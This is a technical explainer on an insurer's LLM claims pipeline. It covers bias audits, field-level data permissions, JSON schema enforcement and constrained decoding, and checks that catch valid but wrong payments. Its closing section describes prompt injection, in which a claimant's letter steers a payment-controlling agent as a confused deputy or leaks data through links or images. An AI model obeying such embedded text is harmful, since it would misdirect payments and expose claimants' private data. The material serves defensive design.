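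Removing names, titles and pronouns may only partly close a gender gap in a model's output. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five older models estimate a salary for each version. The estimates were 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for male versions than for female ones. In a second test, on 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable. The rest came from wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

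The direction of bias also varies. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models using 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. None of the later models tested for gender significantly favoured men when choosing whom to call back, which contrasts with the salary estimates in Keita and colleagues' study. Test results for one model and one kind of output are therefore weak evidence about other models or outputs.

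Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on decisions. Any common difference between their minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, though most of their models shortlisted everyone, which left little room for a gap to appear. They also showed that a test can make models look biased when they are not. When models had to choose one of two equivalent résumés, the selection rates suggested severe discrimination, with a ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparator. When models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94 percent of cases.

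That objection does not invalidate the Singapore results, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties and still found an average gap of 6.5 percentage points between the most and least successful groups. But their clues were deliberately stereotypical, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary applications. Hiring studies cannot settle the question for an insurer, which has to test its own pipeline.

### Why the insurer still needs the protected attributes

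Paired tests do not require real protected attributes, because the tester writes both versions. They show whether a particular clue changes the output, but not whether actual claimants from different groups are treated differently, since real files contain combinations of clues that no tester thought of. To find out, the insurer has to compare outcomes by group, which requires knowing who belongs to each group.

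Guessing group membership from names and addresses distorts the results of fairness audits. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) measures the error using about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, matched with average car-insurance premiums for their area, age and gender. The difference in monthly premium between Black and White drivers was $2.66 with self-reported race and $3.42 with inferred race.

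Two effects pulled in opposite directions. The first is mixing. If the method places n(k→j) people from true group k in labelled group j, the average for that labelled group is

β′(j) = Σ n(k→j) β(k) / n′(j)

where β(k) is the true group's average and n′(j) is the number of people with label j. White drivers labelled as Black pull the Black average towards the White one, and this effect alone would have reduced the gap to 1.71 dollars. But the labels depend partly on where people live, and so do premiums. The errors were therefore not random, and they more than reversed the reduction. For Asian drivers the inferred gap was too small, so no simple correction factor would work.

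The insurer can keep self-reported attributes in a separate store, linked to claims by number. Neither the assessing model nor the claims staff can read it. A test program joins it to the recorded decisions and returns only totals per group, leaving out groups so small that a total would expose one person. The law may limit what the store can contain. Xin and colleagues note that US lenders must collect data on race for mortgages but generally may not for other credit.

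The test should cover the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. Mistral-7B, one of the models Agarwal and colleagues tested, denied the Hispanic-neighbourhood and White-neighbourhood versions of applications at nearly the same rate. But among the New York pairs that it denied in both versions, it gave the vague reason "Other", which an applicant can hardly contest, for 51.3 percent of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7 percent of the White-neighbourhood ones.

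### A list of recipients for each field

All of these arrangements depend on code that sends each sensitive field only to the recipients on that field's permitted list. In Ready Tensor's design, for example, the email tool may receive an email address only in the "to" and "cc" fields, and the policy forbids anything it does not list.

Listing types of data is too coarse for a payment, because an attacker's bank account number has the same type as the legitimate one. The insurer therefore lists specific fields of the claim. If code derives a new value from a restricted field, that value must be restricted too. Labels that follow data through a program can ensure this.

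| Field | Permitted recipient | What the recipient passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account in the claim record | Payment component | Confirmation, with the placeholder restored to the text |
| Birth date | Code that checks the policy's age condition | Whether the traveller meets it |
| Doctor's note | Separate check on the insurer's own machines | Whether the note covers the travel dates |
| Self-reported protected attributes | Bias-test program | Totals per group |

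A small local model extracts the dates of illness from the doctor's note, and code compares them with the travel dates. The assessment receives only a yes or no, whereas field selection alone would have passed it the dates of illness. If the model cannot find the dates, the note goes to a member of staff with permission to read it.

Even a yes-or-no check can reveal the whole period of illness if the caller can choose the dates and try one day after another. The check therefore takes the travel dates from the booking record and returns only one answer per claim. If the policy excludes certain illnesses, a second check can compare the diagnosis with the list of exclusions and also return only yes or no.

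## How a fixed output schema is enforced

The output schema sets the form of the assessing call's answer so that the insurer's code can check it. Developers usually write the schema in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON data. JSON is a text format made of named fields and their values. The pipeline can check a finished response against the schema, or block tokens that would violate the schema while the model generates the response.

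### The schema for the hotel claim

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "evidence": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 1,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "document": {"type": "string", "enum": ["claim", "policy",
            "invoice", "letter_extract", "note_check"]},
          "passage": {"type": "integer"}
        },
        "required": ["document", "passage"],
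        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    },
    "reason_code": {"type": "string", "enum": ["illness", "injury",
      "bereavement", "pregnancy", "jury_service", "job_loss",
      "natural_disaster", "transport_failure", "hotel_closed",
      "travel_warning", "event_not_covered", "policy_expired",
      "condition_excluded", "age_limit", "already_refunded",
      "claimed_too_late", "duplicate_claim", "document_missing",
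      "documents_conflict", "other"]},
    "decision": {"type": "string", "enum": ["pay", "pay_in_part",
      "refuse", "ask_for_document", "refer"]},
    "amount_eur": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 5000}
  },
  "required": ["evidence", "reason_code", "decision", "amount_eur"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A valid response for the hotel claim would point to a passage in the invoice and one in the policy, and give the reason "illness", the decision "pay" and the amount 640.

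| Rule | Response it blocks | Risk without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | A decision to pay with no amount | A later program fills in a default, such as the policy limit |
| Enumeration (a fixed list of values) | "approve" or "probably pay" | A later program has to guess what the word means |
| Whole number from 0 to 5,000 | "640 euros", −640 or 6,400 | The payment program misreads the text or pays above the limit |
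| At least one evidence item | An empty list | Nobody can check the decision against the file |
| Ban on extra fields | An added "payee" field | A later program acts on a field that nobody planned |

The schema has no field for the payee, because code takes the account from the claim record. It also has no free-text fields. The evidence field comes before the decision field so that the decision can depend on the evidence.

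The lists need an option for cases that fit nothing else. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent values. The decision "refer" and the reason "other" give the model a valid answer for a claim that fits no other option.

The rules above still allow a response to combine "refuse" with 640 euros. JSON Schema can express conditions between fields, but support for them varies, so the insurer checks for this combination in ordinary code.

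### Checking the finished response and trying again

In validate-and-retry, the model generates freely and code inspects the result.

1. The prompt contains the schema, including every permitted value.
2. Code parses the response as JSON. A missing bracket, or a sentence in front of the data, makes this step fail.
3. Code compares the parsed fields with the schema and lists the violations.
4. If anything failed, code adds the response and the errors to the conversation and calls the model again.
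5. After a set number of attempts, code stops and reports a failure.

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models, includes a program of this kind. It allows three retries by default, for a maximum of four calls, and records each attempt. If the call itself fails, for example because of a network error, the program stops at once. By default, the model always picks the most likely token, so a retry depends on the error message to change the result.

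The error message should state where the error is, what the code found and what it expected, according to *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026). For the claim, the message could read "amount_eur: found the text '640 euros', expected a whole number". In a small test on 15 games, raw error output brought no further gains between four and eight calls, while one of the models kept improving up to the sixth call with structured messages. Ordinary prose with the same information worked nearly as well as named fields.

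The insurer should have the model retry after an error of form, but send an out-of-range amount to a person. If the model proposes 6,400 euros and the error message gives 5,000 as the maximum, the model may simply propose 5,000 on the next attempt, which passes. The first amount was a sign that the model had misread something, and the retry hides it.

### Blocking invalid tokens during generation

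Constrained decoding applies the schema at every token. Software compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state stands for a position in the response, such as "inside the decision, after the letters 'pay'". Structures that can nest without limit need a grammar, which also keeps track of open brackets. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the software can list the permitted tokens for every state in advance and then simply look them up during generation.

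1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software looks up the current state and sets the score of every token not on its list to minus infinity.
3. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The blocked tokens get zero, and the others are larger than before because they still have to add up to one.
4. The software picks a token and moves to the next state. It can pick the token that ends the response only when the response is complete.

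Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula for the new probabilities. In slightly simplified notation, it is

P′(s) = P(s) · 1[s ∈ V] / Z, with Z = Σ P(v) over all v in V

P(s) is the probability the model assigns to token s, given the text so far, and V is the set of permitted tokens. The term 1[s ∈ V] equals 1 if s is in V and 0 otherwise. Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens.

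Suppose the model has reached the decision field and gives "approve" a probability of 0.5, "pay" 0.3 and "refuse" 0.2. The schema does not permit "approve", so Z, the total probability of the permitted values, is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The new probabilities are 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 for "pay" and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for "refuse".

Masking redistributes probability without regard to meaning. Words for approving the claim had 80 percent of the probability before masking but only 60 percent afterwards, because part of their share went to "refuse". Listing the permitted values in the prompt makes the model less likely to put much probability on other words before masking.

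### How masking can change the answer

The mask checks whether a response can still end validly, but not how likely the model is to end it validly. In a simplified example, the model starts the decision with "pay" in 60 percent of cases and "refuse" in 40 percent. After "pay", it continues with "_nothing" in 90 percent of cases and "_in_part" in 10 percent, but the schema has no value "pay_nothing".

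| Complete answer | Model without a mask | Model's distribution over valid answers | Token-by-token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay_nothing | 54% | – | – |
| pay_in_part | 6% | 13% | 60% |
| refuse | 40% | 87% | 40% |

The third column keeps only the valid answers and rescales their probabilities, so "pay_in_part" gets 6 / 46. Masking gives it 60 percent, because "pay" is a valid beginning and keeps its 60 percent at the first step, and "_in_part" is the only permitted continuation at the second. The most likely decision therefore changes from a refusal to a partial payment.

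To match the third column, the software would have to multiply each first token's probability by the chance that a valid ending follows, which here gives 0.6 × 0.1 against 0.4 × 1. Computing that chance exactly is impractical for a real model, so *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates it with a small additional model that uses the position in the grammar. By a standard measure of distance, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than plain masking did, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. In the paper's example of the problem, a string that should appear in one of every 17 outputs appears in half of them.

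Discarding every invalid response and starting again also gives the third column. However, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that this method has no upper limit on the number of attempts. In the example above, about 9 percent of claims would still lack a valid answer after four attempts. Retrying with an error message is a different method, because the message changes the prompt and therefore the model's probabilities.

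A mask on the amount can be worse than no limit. Suppose another traveller claims 7,200 euros and the model, overlooking the policy limit, begins to write 7200. After "720", another digit would take the amount above 5,000, so the mask only lets the model end the number. The response then proposes 720 euros, which is wrong but valid and below the amount claimed. Without the mask, the model would have written 7200, and a check after generation would have rejected it. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper et al., 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a model about to write "89,000" cannot use the comma and produces 890000.

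### Effects on accuracy

Several studies since 2024 have reported that constrained decoding makes models worse at reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues dispute this. They show that if the schema permits the correct answer, masking the forbidden tokens raises that answer's probability or leaves it unchanged, because each step divides the probability of each permitted token by their total, which is at most 1. They also tested small and medium-sized open models with and without masking, keeping the prompt and format the same, and found that masking matched or improved accuracy. They attribute most of the earlier losses to comparisons in which the prompts or formats differed.

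The proof compares masking with one free attempt, where an invalid answer counts as wrong. In the "pay_nothing" example, suppose the correct decision is to refuse. The free model refuses 40 percent of the time, and so does the masked model, as the proof allows. Discarding invalid answers and trying again would raise the figure to 87 percent. Masking can therefore do at least as well as a single free attempt but worse than retrying until the answer is valid.

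*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a large open model, fell from 92.5 percent in plain JSON to 35.0 percent with constrained decoding, although weaker models tended to benefit. The constrained runs used about half as many tokens on the simplest task (556 against 1,078), which suggests that the prompts differed. The insurer can measure the effect on its own schema by running past claims with and without constrained decoding, using the same prompt.

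### How many real schemas the tools can handle

A tool can enforce only the parts of a schema it supports. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six constrained-decoding systems on most of them. They counted how many schemas each system accepted and how many led to valid output. The table gives their results for simple function calls and for schemas from GitHub with 30 to 100 fields.

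| System | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | 30–100 fields: accepted | 30–100 fields: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 38% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 98% | 95% | 77% | 57% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 79% | 52% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 72% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | – |

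The first five rows come from the same small model (1 billion parameters), so their rates of valid output are not directly comparable with those of OpenAI and Gemini. The commercial services accepted few of the larger schemas but nearly always followed the ones they accepted. Some open systems accepted schemas without enforcing every rule in them. On an official test suite with 45 categories of schema rules, XGrammar let invalid data through at least once in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one.

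The tools have improved since these January 2025 results. In those tests, Outlines typically took 3.5 to 8 seconds to compile a schema, whereas *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports compiling most schemas from the same benchmark within a millisecond. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for numeric limits and for alternatives within a schema.

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, NeurIPS 2025) compares constrained decoding with validate-and-retry on the same schemas, allowing up to five retries.

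| Model | Provider's constrained mode | Free generation, first attempt | With error messages and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 50.2% | 86% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 91% | 98% |

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports that the retries typically add one to three seconds per schema. Part of the gap comes from rules that are hard to enforce one token at a time. A case study on the JSON Schema project's website gives the example of a list without duplicates, which requires the software to remember every earlier item.

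The advantage of retries over the constrained mode depends heavily on the size of the schema. For GPT-5 nano, retries covered 92.1 percent of the largest GitHub schemas and the constrained mode covered 9.5 percent. On simple function calls, retries covered 98.8 percent and the constrained mode 97.0 percent. Retrying with error messages, rather than starting afresh, added 5.5 points on the largest schemas and nothing on function calls. The claim's schema has only four main fields, which makes it comparable to the function calls, so either method should work.

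*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on extracting data from 35 PDF documents under five schemas, a task closer to the insurer's. When the schema was only part of the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts gave valid output. With the providers' structured modes, the number fell to 77. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts when it was only in the prompt. A 369-field schema for financial reports produced no valid output either way.

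Structured mode raised GPT-5.2's share of correct fields on research papers from 6.2 to 51.0 percent, but lowered GPT-5's share on credit agreements from 86.9 to 70.0 percent. The Claude models lost the most, producing valid output only on the sports results. This may partly reflect an early version of the feature. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) records that support for more complex schemas arrived with the general release on 4 February 2026, the same month *ExtractBench* appeared. A developer whose schema has hundreds of fields should still expect to split it across several calls.

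### What the providers guarantee now

OpenAI's guide, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and Google's *Structured outputs* describe support for most of the claim's schema, but that support differs in ways that matter for the amount. The table draws on all three guides.

| Rule in the claim's schema | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Yes | Yes; every field must be required | Yes |
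| Fixed lists of values | Yes, except for capital letters | Yes | Yes |
| Amount from 0 to 5,000 | No | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Yes |
| At least one evidence item | Yes | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Yes |
| Ban on extra fields | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional |

If the insurer sent the schema above to Anthropic's interface unchanged, the range would cause an error. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries avoid this by moving the range into the field's description, and some then check the response against the original schema. With any provider, it is better to check the range afterwards, because enforcing it with a mask can turn 7,200 into 720. Schema support also depends on the model's host. Databricks, which hosts other developers' models, limits schemas to 64 keys and does not enforce list lengths, according to its guide *Structured outputs*.

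Output may not match even a supported schema. If a model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. Anthropic reports the refusal in the stop reason field, but the request still returns HTTP status 200 (success), so a program that checks only the status would miss it. OpenAI uses a separate refusal field. A response that reaches its token limit may stop partway, and both companies mark it as incomplete. Anthropic also warns that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization, typically in a word after a space. This is less likely for the claim's values, which contain no spaces or capitals.

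Defects in the service are another reason to check the output. In 2026, developers on OpenAI's forum reported responses that contained the same JSON twice and responses with stray characters inside text values. Google tells developers to validate the values in their own application because output that fits the schema can still be wrong.

The schema can also expose data. Anthropic stores compiled schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, without the protections it applies to health data in prompts. The insurer should therefore keep names and diagnoses out of the lists of permitted values and use one fixed schema for all claims.

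### What the pipeline does when a response fails

The insurer's code runs the same checks whichever method produced the response.

1. It reads the stop reason before the text. A refusal goes to a person. A response that broke off gets one new attempt with a higher token limit.
2. It parses the text strictly and accepts exactly one JSON object.
3. It validates the object against the full schema, including the range. An amount outside the range goes to a person without a retry.
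4. It checks the rules that involve two fields. A decision to pay needs an amount above zero, and every other decision except "pay_in_part" needs zero. A partial payment must be above zero and below the amount claimed.
5. It retries other errors up to three times and then sends the claim to a person.

The code must not repair a response silently. Some parsers add missing brackets to broken JSON. If the response stops after "amount_eur": 64, such a parser produces a valid proposal to pay 64 euros, although the next token would have made it 640. Translating "approve" into "pay", or filling in a missing amount from the claim record, is just as risky, because the pipeline could then pay a sum the model never proposed. Ignoring capitalization is safe here because no two values in the schema differ only in case, but the rule should be written down, and the code should log each use of it.

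A failed response should not count as a refusal of the claim either, because the traveller would then lose 640 euros over a missing bracket. The payment stays blocked, and the claim enters a queue, marked as not yet assessed, with every attempt and its errors. The same applies if the provider rejects the schema. Resending the request without the schema would keep the claims moving but remove the control.

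## What a valid schema does not guarantee

A response can pass every check in the schema and still propose the wrong payment, as in this one for the hotel claim:

```json
{
  "evidence": [{"document": "invoice", "passage": 4},
               {"document": "policy", "passage": 12}],
  "reason_code": "illness",
  "decision": "pay",
  "amount_eur": 460
}
```

The response parses as JSON, and it matches the schema because 460 is a whole number between 0 and 5,000 and the other fields contain allowed values. But the invoice total is 640 euros, so the traveller would receive 180 euros too little. A rule against paying more than the amount claimed would not catch this, since 460 is less. Code can check the syntax and the schema from the response alone, but to check whether 460 is correct, it needs something to compare the number with.

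### How often valid output contains wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in 21 models. Each task combined a source, a question and a schema, and the researchers compared each value in the response with a reference answer written by people. The sources were 5,000 text records, 209 document images and 115 meeting recordings. The models received every source as text, so mistakes in reading images or hearing speech would not affect the results. Every model passed the schema check more than 84 percent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 percent of the values right. The table shows the model with the most accurate values for each kind of source.

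| Source | Best model | Passed the schema check | Values correct | Responses with every value correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Document images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | under 1% |

The wrong values often looked plausible. In one meeting, participants said the target market was people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35".

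The scoring was strict. "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American", as did a correct list in a different order. A response that failed the schema check scored zero for all its values. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and several of the models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, now have successors. The figures therefore underestimate how well a current model would do if it reasoned before answering. Exact matching is still the right standard for a payment.

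When Singh and colleagues enforced the schema during generation with three models on the meetings, the share of correct values changed only slightly, by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

Tool calls can also be valid but wrong. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing a schema left their shares of correct calls unchanged at 55.5 and 54.5 percent. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5 to 100 percent, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0 to 57.5 percent. Verma suggests that the model had already been getting these extra calls right, but in a form the parser rejected.

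Constrained decoding can correct a value of the wrong type, but it does not ensure that the output completes the task. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Two of them wrote the prices on a receipt as text, and the constraint made them produce the right numbers. Across all tasks, it raised schema validity to 100 percent for every model. But one task required a web search and an email, and the smallest model always requested only the search, which the schema allowed. A schema requiring two calls would have forced a second one without making it useful. Another model produced both calls, but the body of its email contained only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

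### The dispute over lost accuracy

Having to follow a schema may also make the model's answer worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned less well when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. On tasks where the model picked from a list, JSON often did as well as free text or better. Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In a puzzle about the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode response.

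In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts for JSON and free text had differed. One JSON prompt told the model to use a tool without naming the tool or the fields, or mentioning JSON. Kurt, who works for .txt, a company that sells structured-generation software, reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Structured output scored slightly higher on all three, for example 77 percent to 73 percent on the last-letter puzzle.

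That reply holds for the model Kurt tested, but not for all models. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced Kurt's result and then ran the same tasks on GPT-4o-mini. When the prompt included three worked examples, accuracy on a shuffled-object tracking task was 92.7 percent in free text and 65.9 percent with an enforced schema. Without examples, the gap was much smaller, with 95.1 percent in free text and 89.8 percent with the schema.

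Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found no causal effect of the format on GPT-4o's answers in 43 of 48 scenarios. The scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two thresholds of statistical significance, so they are not 48 independent results. The tests could also have missed small effects. The main experiments requested the format in the prompt but did not enforce it.

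### Losses by model and task

Small models can lose a great deal. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, compared JSON that the prompt merely requested with JSON that the decoder enforced, on the same problems. The loss is

Tax = max(0, A(requested) − A(enforced))

where A is the share of correct answers. It was 11.9 points for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, 20.0 points with 1.5 billion and 15.3 points with 3 billion. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion, gave more correct answers under the constraint, which the formula counts as a tax of zero. The first three rows below average the three models under 3 billion parameters, and the calendar row is for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion alone.

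| Task | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| Tracking objects | 29.0% | 16.5% |
| True-or-false logic | 36.8% | 33.3% |
| Calendar entry | 91.5% | 48.0% |

On two further tasks, the models got almost nothing right with or without enforcement. The arithmetic result looks worse than it would be in a pipeline, because most responses without enforcement were malformed and only 3.3 percent were correct answers that a program could have used.

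The calendar result is more worrying, because every response was valid in both versions. Of the 104 errors under the enforced schema, 102 involved only a wrong duration. In one, the request was for a 30-minute meeting and the model entered 180, which a calendar program would have accepted.

Larger models lose less accuracy when they have to fill in a schema, unless the task is close to the limit of what they can do. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models hard mathematics problems and a long JSON template with fields for the known values, the approach and each step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7 percent with the template and 89.3 percent in free text. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 percent, largely because it reached its token limit before it had finished. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when it had four times as many tokens and no response was cut short. On problems from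 the AIME, a mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2 to 91.0 percent, or seven problems out of 133.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss comes mainly from asking for a format or from enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) attributes it to the request. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and blocking invalid tokens lowered them by another 1.6. Verma found the reverse in three models, where the request lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, while enforcement lowered them by 1.2 to 25.3 points. Both studies included Qwen3-8B. Asking it for JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points on the competition problems in *The Format Tax* and raised it by 4.2 points on Verma's school problems. Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement, which would fit Fan's results.

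Enforcing a schema can reduce the number of correct answers. This is consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues that masking cannot make a single attempt worse, because the proof applies only to responses that the schema permits. A model writing freely may work through the problem before it starts the JSON, and a mask that forbids this text also removes the correct answers that depended on it.

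Assessing the claim is more like picking from lists than solving competition mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues also found no average loss from JSON in three recent commercial models. One of them was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a large drop in Fan's test, but with a much longer template. A current large model should therefore lose little when assessing the claim. The small local model that reads the doctor's note is the greater risk, and the insurer should test it with and without the constraint.

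### Reasoning before the verdict

The remedy with the best evidence is to let the model reason freely before it fills in the schema. A pipeline can do this with two calls, one to answer in ordinary prose and one to convert the answer to the schema. Lee and colleagues compared this two-call method with a single formatted call in 72 combinations of model, task and format. Using two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Turning on a model's built-in reasoning raised accuracy more, by 9.2 points on average, but lowered it in 11 combinations. In Fan's test, reasoning first raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 54.3 to 82.0 percent, still below the 89.0 percent it reached in free text.

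A model can reason freely and then produce structured output in a single call. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a decoder that enforces the format only after the model generates a trigger token. A simpler option is to put a reasoning field at the start of the schema. In Ray's small study of four models, 26.8 percent of answers were correct when the schema covered only the answer, 36.5 percent when it included a reasoning field, and 40.7 percent when the model reasoned before any schema applied.

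The reasoning field has to come before the verdict, because a model cannot base its verdict on reasoning it has not yet written. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that putting the conclusion first removed the benefit of a prompt designed to improve reasoning. The effect can be small on simple tasks. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B judged factual claims correctly 69.7 percent of the time with the verdict first and 72.5 percent with the justification first.

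The claim's schema puts the evidence before the decision, but the evidence consists of document names and passage numbers, so the model has no room to work out an amount. The insurer can turn on the model's reasoning, or have the model answer in prose first and convert that answer to the schema in a second call. Code should never act on the prose, and it still has to check the final amount because the conversion can introduce errors, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B.

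### A permitted value for "unknown"

The options "refer" and "other" cover claims that fit no other option, but a required field without such an option can still force the model to invent a value. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence* gives the example of a receipt-extraction program that receives a picture of an elephant.

In the hotel claim, the quarantined call has to return a cancellation date, but the traveller may not have mentioned one. The insurer should allow the field to be empty and add a second field for the reason (not stated, illegible or contradictory). The reason matters because the traveller can supply a missing date, while a member of staff may be able to read a blurred one. Later code must not fill the empty field with a default such as today's date.

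A schema can let a model ask for clarification or reject a request, but the model may still not do so when it should. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders, using a schema that let them accept an order, ask for clarification or reject it for safety. With the schema enforced, every response was valid. GPT-OSS 120B got 81.3 percent of the orders completely right and never accepted one that it should have queried or rejected. Qwen3-30B wrongly accepted 14.3 percent of all orders, and Gemma-2-2B wrongly accepted 41.7 percent. In one case, a customer who wanted no dairy asked for cheese sauce on the fries, and Qwen3-30B accepted the order.

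A model's score on ordinary tasks is a poor predictor of whether it will refrain from calling a tool when none fits the request. In Verma's test, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were almost equally good at choosing the right tool call, but when no tool fitted, Llama correctly made no call in 79.0 percent of cases and Mistral in 46.0 percent.

The insurer can measure this on a sample of its own letters by deleting the date from half of them. It then counts how often the model invents a date for the altered letters and how often it answers "unknown" for the others. It needs both figures because a model that always answers "unknown" would never invent a date but would be useless.

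### Four rules for the hotel claim

Checks beyond the schema compare the response with itself, with the documents and with the insurer's records. Li recommends checking each order against the restaurant's catalogue and safety policy, and stopping it if a check fails. The hotel invoice lists four nights at 160 euros each and no refund. After validating the schema, the insurer's code could apply these rules to every proposed payment:

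| Rule | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic:** nights × price per night − refund = proposed amount | 460 instead of 640; a claim for more than the invoice shows | A forged invoice with correct sums; a price misread as 115, which also gives 460 |
| **Fields that must agree:** "pay" requires the full amount in the claim record, and each reason permits only certain decisions | "pay" with 460 euros; a payment with the reason "policy_expired" | "pay_in_part" with 460 euros; a wrong reason that fits the decision |
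| **Database:** the policy was in force on the relevant dates, and nobody has paid for this booking before | An expired policy; a second claim for the same stay | An error in the record; a claim for the same stay at another insurer |
| **Spending limit:** the amount is no higher than the claim or the cover left for the year | The planted 5,000 euros; several claims that together exceed the cover | 460 instead of 640; 640 euros for an illness that the policy excludes |

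A proposal for a partial payment of 460 euros passes the last three rules, and the arithmetic rule would also stop legitimate deductions, such as an excess the traveller must pay. Code should therefore recalculate each deduction from the policy record. If it cannot account for the missing 180 euros, the claim goes to a person.

The claimed amount comes from the traveller's form, but a model reads the price per night from the invoice. If the same call supplies both the price and the proposed amount, one mistake can affect both, and the arithmetic rule will still pass. A separate extraction makes this less likely, although two models may still misread the same blurred digit.

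Rules can also stop correct payments. The schema accepts only whole euros, so no amount it accepts can exactly match an invoice for 640.50 euros, and the rule has to allow a difference of less than one euro. An invoice that includes a tourist tax would fail the arithmetic rule until someone added a term for the tax. The insurer should run each rule on past claims with known correct decisions and count the errors it catches and the correct payments it blocks.

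When a rule fails, the code should hold the payment and show both values to a member of staff. As with a malformed response, the code must not correct the amount itself, because the form can also be wrong. The traveller may have typed 640 for an invoice of 460 euros.

All four rules would still pass a payment of 640 euros if the model had overlooked an exclusion in the policy wording.

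## Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The rules for the hotel claim check a payment after a model has proposed it. Before that point, the insurer can also control which model calls read the letter and what those calls may pass on.

Suppose one agent both reads a letter and controls payments. Because the model receives the letter and its own instructions as one sequence of tokens, the letter can affect whether the agent pays, how much and to whom. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who has fewer. Willison (2023) concludes in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that a model exposed to untrusted text should have no tools that an attacker could abuse. If its prompt also contains private data, its answers should not include links to unapproved addresses or images from them, because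 opening the link or loading the image can send that data to whoever runs the address.

### Separating reading from acting

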